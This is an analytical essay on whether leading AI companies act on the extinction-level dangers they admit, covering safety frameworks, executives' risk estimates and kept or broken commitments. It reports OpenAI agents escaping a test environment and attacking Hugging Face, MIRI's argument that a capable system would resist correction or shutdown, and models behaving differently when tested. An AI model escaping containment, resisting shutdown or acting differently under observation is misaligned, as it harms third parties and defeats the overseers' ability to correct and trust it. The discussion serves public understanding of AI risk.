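# Do AI developers act on the dangers they acknowledge?

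## What does it mean to treat AI danger as the starting point, and what counts as acting on it?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The leaders of several of them say that the technology could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and they continue to build it. To judge whether their actions match their warnings, we need to know how these models are made and what a company that believed its warnings would have to do differently.

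Such a company is usually called a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The main American-owned ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. China and Europe have their own. When the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI safety, graded the field in July 2026, it also included Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A 2025 California statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

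### From training to release

Developers build these models in stages, which overlap in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes the first stage as collecting and cleaning enormous quantities of text, images and other data. The next is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from that data. Whenever the model makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model picks up language, facts and patterns that nobody programmed in.

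After pretraining, developers refine the model. One way is a reinforcement learning run, in which they reward outputs they want, such as tasks done well, and penalise those they do not. Developers used to get most of their gains from making pretraining bigger. By the start of 2026, a growing share came from these later stages of training and from letting a model work longer on each question.

After training, a company can deploy a model internally, which means using it for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. It can also release the model, which means giving outsiders access through an app, a paid API or a downloadable file. A company can therefore stop by declining to start pretraining, halting a reinforcement learning run, keeping its own staff from using the model, or keeping it from the public. These are very different sacrifices, and a company that announces a "pause"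 may not make clear which one it means.

Internal deployment matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with ever less human involvement. In June 2026, OpenAI predicted that this would arrive by March 2028, while Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it for its own research may have done nothing to slow the development that worries people most.

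### What could go wrong

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. California's statute sets a much lower bar. In AGORA's text of it, the term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. An executive and a critic who both talk about catastrophic risk may therefore mean harms that differ by many orders of magnitude.

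Some of these harms need a malicious person, but others could come from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people, argues in detail that misalignment could be fatal. It compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win and finds another plan whenever an opponent blocks one. It argues that a far more capable system with the same persistence and the wrong goal would treat human attempts to correct it or switch it off as another obstacle. The system would do this even without a survival instinct, because it could not reach its goal while switched off. MIRI adds that many of these problems will not show up in weaker models, so developers would have to solve them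 on the "first critical try".

People disagree about how far that picture applies to real systems, but milder misalignment has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers' main written response to these dangers is the safety framework, a company's published rules for which model abilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those rules call for extra safeguards or a halt. The frameworks vary, and among those compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, xAI's stands out for relying heavily on numerical test scores.

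### Two meanings of "table stakes"

In poker, table stakes is the rule that players may bet only the money they have on the table when the hand begins. Business people gave the phrase a different meaning, which Wiktionary's *table stakes* defines as whatever someone must put up just to take part, let alone win. Its example, from a marketing book, is that a brand gets no credit for sounding human because every brand has to do that.

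The phrase has two uses when applied to AI. In one, people design a plan by starting from the assumption of danger. MIRI's researchers are the purest example. They begin with the claim that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would probably kill everyone if researchers built it with anything like today's methods, and only then ask what policy could prevent that. They put the risk above 90% without an aggressive response from governments. A company that put it at 5% could reason in the same order, by asking which plans would be acceptable at that level of risk.

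The alternative is to start with a solution and assume that the danger fits it. OpenAI did something like this in June 2026 when it argued, according to Daily Sabah, that society can make AI safe with the right guardrails, as it eventually did for cars with seatbelts, speed limits and driving licences. But those remedies came after many crashes, which society survived and learned from. The analogy holds only if society can also survive and learn from the first serious AI accident. OpenAI also raised the idea of an international body that could slow development if necessary. Testing a model before release can rest on a similar assumption, that dangerous behaviour will appear in the test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Someone who began with the danger would ask early on what happens if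 a model behaves well only during tests.

In its other use, "table stakes" means that a company that admits the danger has met an entry requirement but proved nothing about its conduct. The admission may even benefit the company. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), analysts and former government evaluators suggested that the two companies were seeking public favour and a hand in writing their own rules, shortly before midterm elections and planned share sales. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, called the companies' requests to coordinate on safety "moat digging", meaning keeping challengers out (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for years. Both accounts could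 be true, and reading the warnings more closely can't settle the matter.

Some people do give credit for acknowledgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records, company by company, what leaders have said in public about extreme risks and which statements they have signed. Such a record can be useful, because leaders who deny the danger have no reason to guard against it, and others can hold leaders to what they have admitted. But leaders can say more about the danger while their companies do less about it. In July 2026 the same institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

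### Why the developer should carry the burden of proof

The argument for taking the danger as a baseline goes roughly like this:

1. The worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should plan for it.
2. If AI goes wrong in the way some of its makers fear, the harm could reach everyone alive.
3. So only very good evidence that the probability is minute would justify setting the danger aside.
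4. A developer creates the danger by choice, exposes people who never agreed to it, and holds most of the evidence about its own models.
5. So the developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before going on. Critics should not have to show that it is dangerous.

The first three steps come from the philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The bar for taking a precaution drops as the possible harm grows. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size L that has probability p. On average, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L. If the harm is a thousand times larger, a probability a thousand times smaller justifies the same precaution. Price compares the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, with a failure that could kill eight billion people.

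Price then connects this to burdens of proof, using examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the side that risks the worse mistake has more to prove. Price argues that with AI, this is the side that dismisses the danger.

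Price uses commercial flying as a yardstick. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, but each new model could count as one. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a model every four to six weeks in June 2026, a pace that would produce about 200 releases in ten years. Spread evenly, a 10% risk comes to about one in 2,000 per release, or 5,000 times Price's limit. Every number here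 is debatable, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

Price was criticizing a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of AI doomsday, and his conclusion is about who may ignore a risk, not about developers. The further demand that developers "prove it safe or stop" draws on how other industries work. According to MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), nuclear operators may run a plant only if they understand its mechanisms deeply and have enough backup systems to recover from several unprecedented failures. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody has a method for making a smarter-than-human system behave as its developers intend, and that until someone does, the absence of proof counts against going ahead.

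That last point also shows a weakness in the licensing analogy. A regulator can license a reactor because engineers know how to demonstrate that it is safe. No one yet knows how to do this for advanced AI, so a strict rule might amount to an indefinite ban, which would also do harm. Bengio replies that finding the cure for cancer a bit later is acceptable if it avoids gambling everyone's life. His reply is convincing for a short delay but less so for a very long one. The argument establishes who should produce the evidence, but how much evidence is enough is still disputed.

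### Objections

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks the premise is false. He writes that no one knows how to build superintelligent machines, and that if they are possible, many technical innovations are still needed. He regards recursive self-improvement as a futurist trope from the 1960s that lets people skip the details.

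Bengio answers this kind of objection by arguing that capability trends point the other way, that most researchers, himself included, did not foresee ChatGPT's abilities, and that laws and treaties take years to put in place. Newport says "We don't even know if they're possible", but not knowing whether something is possible is not evidence that its probability is tiny. He also allows that current systems could cause "cyber mayhem", which might well cross California's $1 billion threshold without superintelligence.

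However, Newport's objection matters less than it seems for judging the companies. A leader who says there is a real chance of disaster but acts as though there were none is inconsistent, whether or not the disaster is possible.

The probabilities are guesses, as critics also complain. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying he would tell governments 10% over 20 years but actually thinks "more than 50%". Even in rocketry, where engineers had parts to test, Price notes that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. Poor estimates don't justify ignoring the danger, since the argument needs only that nobody can confidently put the probability below a very low threshold. A harder objection is that any sufficiently frightening story would then demand action,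 however silly. Price's safeguard is to listen to people with relevant expertise. This filters out the silly stories, but he concedes that there are major figures on both sides about AI, so it doesn't settle the argument.

The strongest objection is that the assumption can justify anything. Newport argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames the Hugging Face attack on that attitude, based partly on conversations with people connected to the companies, though he grants that commercial pressure may have played a part.

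People with the same fear of AI have made very different plans. MIRI's researchers conclude that governments must stop development. Anthropic has long defended a race to the top, the claim that a safety-minded company at the front can push rivals to adopt better practices. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided that this was not enough. In an essay (extracts in Common Dreams), he called for pacing, or slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Others conclude that they should develop advanced AI before anyone else does.

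But assuming that AI is dangerous does not settle what to do about it. The argument "this could kill everyone, so we must build it" also assumes that rivals would build it anyway, and less carefully, and that a company can use its lead to make AI safer. Both are empirical claims that could be wrong. If the burden of proof rests with whoever adds to the danger, they must prove these claims too.

### Four tests for an action

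If acknowledgement earns no credit, conduct has to, and conduct is easy to misread. Four questions help.

**Did the company give something up?** This could be time, money or competitive position. Companies give up little for much of their safety work, because it also makes a better product. For example, customers like a model that follows instructions.

**Was danger the reason?** Companies delay products over bugs, lawsuits and shortages, and may afterwards describe the delay as caution.

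Whether a company would have made a safety decision anyway is a separate question from why it made it. Managers may stop a launch out of sincere fear on a day when it could not have gone ahead anyway. A costly action, in the strict sense, is a safety decision that gives up time, money or competitive position and that the company would not otherwise have made.

**Can outsiders check it?** If they cannot, the answers to the other questions rest on the company's word.

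The same questions apply when a company fails to act. Releasing on schedule doesn't prove recklessness if the tests found no problems, so a critic has to show that the company had reason to stop and what it would have lost by stopping.

Larkfield, an invented developer, plans to release a model on 1 March. In late February its chief executive announces a delay until 1 May, because tests found that the model can break into well-defended computer networks.

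The first consideration is what the delay cost Larkfield. At the pace of mid-2026, each leading rival could release one or two new models in those two months. If Larkfield expected the model to earn $150 million a month, it would miss $300 million in expected revenue from that model, but its true loss might be $80 million because most customers would keep paying for the older model or sign up in May. Meanwhile, Larkfield's own engineers have used the new model since January to write code and help design its successor, and they continue to do so during the delay. The company has therefore given up sales and perhaps some customers, but no ground in the race towards more capable systems.

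The evidence that Larkfield acted because of the danger is fairly good. The safety team's memo predates the announcement, the company's framework has a capability threshold for hacking, and engineers spend March and April adding safeguards and repeating the tests. Larkfield also plans to sell shares in June, when a reputation for caution might please investors. Even with mixed motives, the company still acted on the danger if the danger would have been reason enough without the share sale, and the memo's date is some evidence that it would have been.

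Then it turns out that the data centre meant to serve customers could not open before 10 April, so the release would have slipped by 40 days even without any safety finding. Danger accounts for the remaining 21 days, about a third of the delay, and the loss that counts falls to under $30 million. AGORA's text of the California statute also requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If Larkfield's framework required the hold, even those 21 days were legal compliance, and the credit belongs to whoever wrote the rule and resisted loosening it.

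An outsider might not be able to find out even the original date if Larkfield never published it. When a large developer releases a model, California law requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, though it may black out trade secrets. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The company's regular summaries of the risks from internal use go to a state emergency office and are exempt from public records requests, so an official might learn that staff were using the model all along, but a reporter would not.

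An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, would be best placed to see the memo and the data-centre schedule. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would bring in such evaluators, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The same newsletter reports that six US companies signed an accord at the end of September that includes independent outside assessment, but the commitment is voluntary. If an evaluator could see Larkfield's records but not publish what they contained, the public would still know only that there was a two-month delay and how the company explained it.

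## What have AI company leaders said about the danger, and do they mean it?

Some of the warnings came before the companies existed. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, arguing that people should fear AI. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It would not have to be evil, he argued, because it could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal that required resources they were using. That June, Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, 2015). He and others founded OpenAI that December.

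Elon Musk, another of the founders, shared this fear and had already funded work on it. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI risk when MIRI ran on about $1 million a year. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), estimated a 5% to 50% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

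Altman was still blunt in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Bove (2023) reported in Fortune that he described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us". He was more careful in front of Congress. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered by talking about jobs.

Two weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the best-known warning, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. The list in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Anthropic's president, OpenAI's chief scientist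 and chief technology officer, two co-founders of Musk's xAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so it did not commit the signatories to any action.

For the next two years the chief executives mostly sounded more cheerful. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think everyone would go extinct and that he expected "the best world ever". In September 2024, days before OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round, he published an essay that did not mention extinction. Amodei, who had a reputation as a pessimist, wrote 14,000 words that October on how well things could go.

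Amodei's tone darkened first. In September 2025 an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", slang in the field for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) also cited Musk's figure of up to 20% and a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was optimistic but thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and well.

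On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed with him and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years. Within a week Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk had endorsed him, according to Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects ‘AI will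 end the world’ claim*.

### What the percentages cover

These figures don't all measure the same thing, though news stories often line them up as if they did. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave two very different numbers in the spring of 2023 because he was estimating different events, not because he had changed his mind. One was the 10–20% that Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, and the other was about 50%.

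| Who and when | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takes over and many or most people die | Not stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Musk, by 2025 | 10–20% | AI kills off humankind | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
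| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next ten years |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, September 2026 | 0% | The end of the world | By 2030 |

Pachocki and Marks gave no number.

The conditions attached to a probability matter as much as the event it describes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that anybody builds powerful AI in the next decade, and a 50% chance that disaster soon follows if they do. Their probability of disaster is 50% given powerful AI, but about 10% for the decade (0.2 × 0.5). Two people who give those two figures may not disagree. Hubinger's figure also has a condition. According to TechSpot, he thinks the risk from current models is low, and he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

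Amodei's 25% is the least precise of these figures, and it looks more like a rough sense of the odds than an estimate of extinction. The interviewer asked about the destruction of humanity, but Amodei gave the chance of things going badly. He also gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for anything in between.

A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers shows how unreliable such estimates are. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the typical respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. When asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the typical respondent answered 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number.

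So the figures can't be used to rank who is most worried, and averaging them would be meaningless. The newsletter Interconnects similarly complains that people in this debate use "existential risk" for very different things, though its author credits Hubinger with at least being clear. The figures do show that several people in charge of building AI put the chance of a disaster far above Price's yardstick from commercial flying.

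### Who does not warn

Most leaders of the biggest technology companies sound nothing like this. Huang, whose company sells the chips that train most leading models, told CBS in September 2026 that the warnings were irresponsible and that the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He gave his 0% in reply to Coxon's talk of 2030. Most of the decade in Hubinger's estimate falls after that date, so the two figures conflict less directly than they seem to, but Huang plainly rejects the whole idea.

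In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, put the chance of AI wiping people out below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid doing so. By September 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing about remedies, and he thought competition and legal liability gave each company reason enough to be careful on its own. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". Some of Meta's senior researchers seem to have been more worried. Nolan counts Meta staff among more than 1,300 employees who signed a July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

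No one from Amazon signed the 2023 extinction statement, as CIO Dive noted, and in 2026 the company said it saw no need to choose between progress and safety. Microsoft's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. But its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the extinction statement that year, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division.

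### Testing the explanations

If the leaders mean what they say, we should find them warning of the danger before doing so benefited them, in private as well as in public, and sometimes when it hurts them. We should also find that people with better information are more worried.

The early record is consistent with sincerity. Altman had no AI company when he wrote his post, and the idea that AI might kill everyone predates the post. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, traces the idea to papers that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was publishing by 2008, when "it was complete science fiction" to discuss such systems. Goedecke finds the doom scenarios too silly to believe, but he thinks the people who believe them have "earned the right to be treated as sincere". His argument is stronger for the researchers who came out of Yudkowsky's community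 than for every executive who later adopted its language.

The private record points the same way as the public statements, though less clearly. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Altman wasn't writing for customers or regulators, but he was trying to win over a rich man well known for fearing AI, and the email was likely to please him.

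More recent evidence comes from insiders. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Coxon says that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. The Axios journalists had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and describe them as increasingly spooked. If that is right, the public statements understate the speakers' fears rather than exaggerate them. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* adds that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising their value.

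Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is the most quoted piece of this evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Senior staff see unreleased models and internal test results, which would explain the pattern if those are frightening. But senior staff also tend to own more shares. And at a company whose founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted AI built more carefully, senior staff may have been worried before they became senior. Marks was also giving an impression, not reporting a survey.

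If the warnings are marketing, they should start when companies have something to sell, peak when they need money, and come loudest from whoever gains most from excitement about AI. Daily Sabah reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, and that LeCun has made similar arguments. The article also quotes the academic Gary Marcus, who said the talk of a slowdown came off as "pre-IPO marketing", a way to calm public hostility to AI before the companies sold shares.

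The timing of the warnings in 2026 does look bad. Both companies announced preliminary filings for a share listing in early June, within days of new warnings. When Hubinger posted in September, Anthropic was weeks from a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But in the same months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and models began doing a serious share of AI research, so sincere leaders would also have been more alarmed in 2026.

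The years from 2023 to 2025 give better evidence for choosing between the two explanations. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars, and Altman talked about extinction less. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that warning of extinction helps sell AI. It suggests that he thought such warnings were bad for business, or that he had become less worried. Huang's case also counts against the theory, since hardly anyone has made more money from excitement about AI, and he says the risk is zero.

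The warnings also include admissions that would be odd in advertising. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its central safety problem. Pachocki disclosed that OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable as the models improved. A paragraph on extinction in a share prospectus, however, would be little evidence of what anyone believes, because the law requires companies to disclose serious risks there.

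The claim about regulation holds up better than the claim about hype. Amodei asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace, and Huang has a point when he says such companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back, whatever their reason. But if the companies wanted regulation to crush smaller rivals, they should be lobbying hard for it. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state bills that would require outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI is resisting oversight of dangers it acknowledges, which is damning for a different reason.

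Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is "in the present", from job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Critics who share her view often conclude that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. If distraction were the purpose, we would expect the leaders who warn about extinction to say little about present harms, and the companies with the most to hide to warn the most.

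The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that AI leaders warn about extinction to distract people from other harms. Amodei has also said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs, and Pachocki warns in his essay about extreme concentration of power. Without admitting wrongdoing, Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. It had more reason than most companies to want a distraction, yet its chief executive is among those who warn least about extinction.

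Talk of extinction can still distract from present harms even if nobody intends it to. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and legislators have limited time. But the same article notes that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before that week, so extinction had not displaced those worries. Whittaker can also be right that present harms deserve more attention even if every executive is sincere about future ones.

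### Why sincerity settles less than it seems to

The evidence suggests that these leaders believe their own warnings, though it is stronger for Amodei, Hubinger and Pachocki than for Altman, whose emphasis has shifted the most. They may also be acting out of self-interest. Marks says developers continue despite the risk both because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals.

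Goedecke writes that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it, and someone who believes this has reason both to be terrified and to want to own it. To an investor, a warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that the product will be extraordinarily capable. So a leader can say something true and frightening, notice that it helps the company, and say it more often when it helps most. Papers from Musk's lawsuit contain a small example of mixed motives. In 2017 Greg Brockman, who had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit that would make AI safe for everyone, asked himself in a private journal what would take him to a billion dollars.

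Sincere fear does not reliably lead to caution either. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Cal Newport takes Hubinger at his word and condemns Anthropic for that reason. He argues that if the fear were fake, Anthropic would be guilty of bad taste, but if it is real, the company is knowingly taking part in something that its own staff think might kill everyone.

Musk's fear of AI has turned into resignation. In July 2025, after his company released Grok-4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Zuckerberg, who has never sounded afraid, says that Meta held back an AI agent for several months in 2026 to make it more secure. Whether or not the delay hurt Meta, it did not depend on his believing that AI could end the world.

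## Have the companies kept their published safety promises?

Promises are easier to judge than sincerity because anyone can compare them with what a company later did. Since 2023 the leading developers have made five important sets of published safety promises. They have followed through on many of the commitments that were cheap or good for business. OpenAI appears to have broken the most expensive promise, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies have kept several of the others.

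### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI did not sign.

The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could keep releasing models at the level of GPT-4 without doing anything it had promised. The September version was broader, covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

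Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. The White House text did not define what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers split it into 30 short passages and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

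| Commitment | What signatories promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Empower trust and safety teams; advance safety, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% |
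| Information sharing | Share information on dangerous abilities and evaded safeguards with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change; educate workers, students and citizens | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
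| Model weight security | Protect the numbers that make up an unreleased model from theft | 3 | 17% |

The paper also gives 23% for weight security, because it scores the software company Palantir at zero in one place and at full marks in another. OpenAI scored highest overall with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

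Anthropic's score shows how the rubric works. The company earned 16 points by meeting all three indicators on red-teaming, all four on information sharing, both on third-party reporting and all seven on public reporting. It got two of the three points for weight security because it had described its defences and a programme for catching insider threats, but had not specifically said that it limited access to the weights to staff who needed it. It got two of four for societal risk research, earning points for its safety research and for reporting child abuse material but not for privacy or for empowering its trust and safety team. It got none of the three points for society's greatest challenges. The researchers did not count its courses on using Claude because the courses were not aimed at students or workers.

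That makes 20 points. The last four came from watermarking, where Anthropic scored full marks by default because it made no audio or image models. Its total was 24 out of 30, or 80%. Without the watermarking indicators it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, level with Google. Many of the other high watermarking scores were also given by default, so watermarking's place as the best-kept promise in the table is less impressive than it looks. The eight companies that did make audio or image models still averaged 84%.

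The total also counts a worker training scheme the same as a programme against insider theft. The commitments most relevant to catastrophic risk are red-teaming, information sharing, third-party reporting and model-weight security, which together have 12 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each met 11 of those, Google met seven and Meta six. The gap between the companies is much wider here than in the overall scores.

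The low averages for weight security and third-party reporting probably have different causes. A company with excellent security has some reason not to describe it, so a zero for weight security could mean carelessness or discretion. But a company that pays outsiders to report flaws wants them to know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on third-party reporting, most likely because they were not doing it.

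Earning a point doesn't show that a promise changed a company's behavior. Every signatory reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to sell their models. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company was also acting against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

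### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI also promised 20% of its computing power to a new team, Superalignment, that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Computing power is one of a frontier developer's scarcest resources, and OpenAI could not have used the team's share to train or sell anything else. If it had kept this promise, doing so would probably have counted as a costly action.

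Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI never gave the team the promised 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for AI chips, and that the team's total budget never came close to that share. By then the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment.

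According to Quartz, one source told Fortune that OpenAI had never specified whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If it meant 5%, falling well short of 20% in the first ten months would not by itself break the promise. The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI broke it, as is OpenAI's decision to close the team with more than three years of the pledge left. All of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been angry at the company, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team received.

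In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is the same percentage as in its 2023 pledge, but that pledge was for research on controlling much more capable models, not for monitoring the ones OpenAI already has.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

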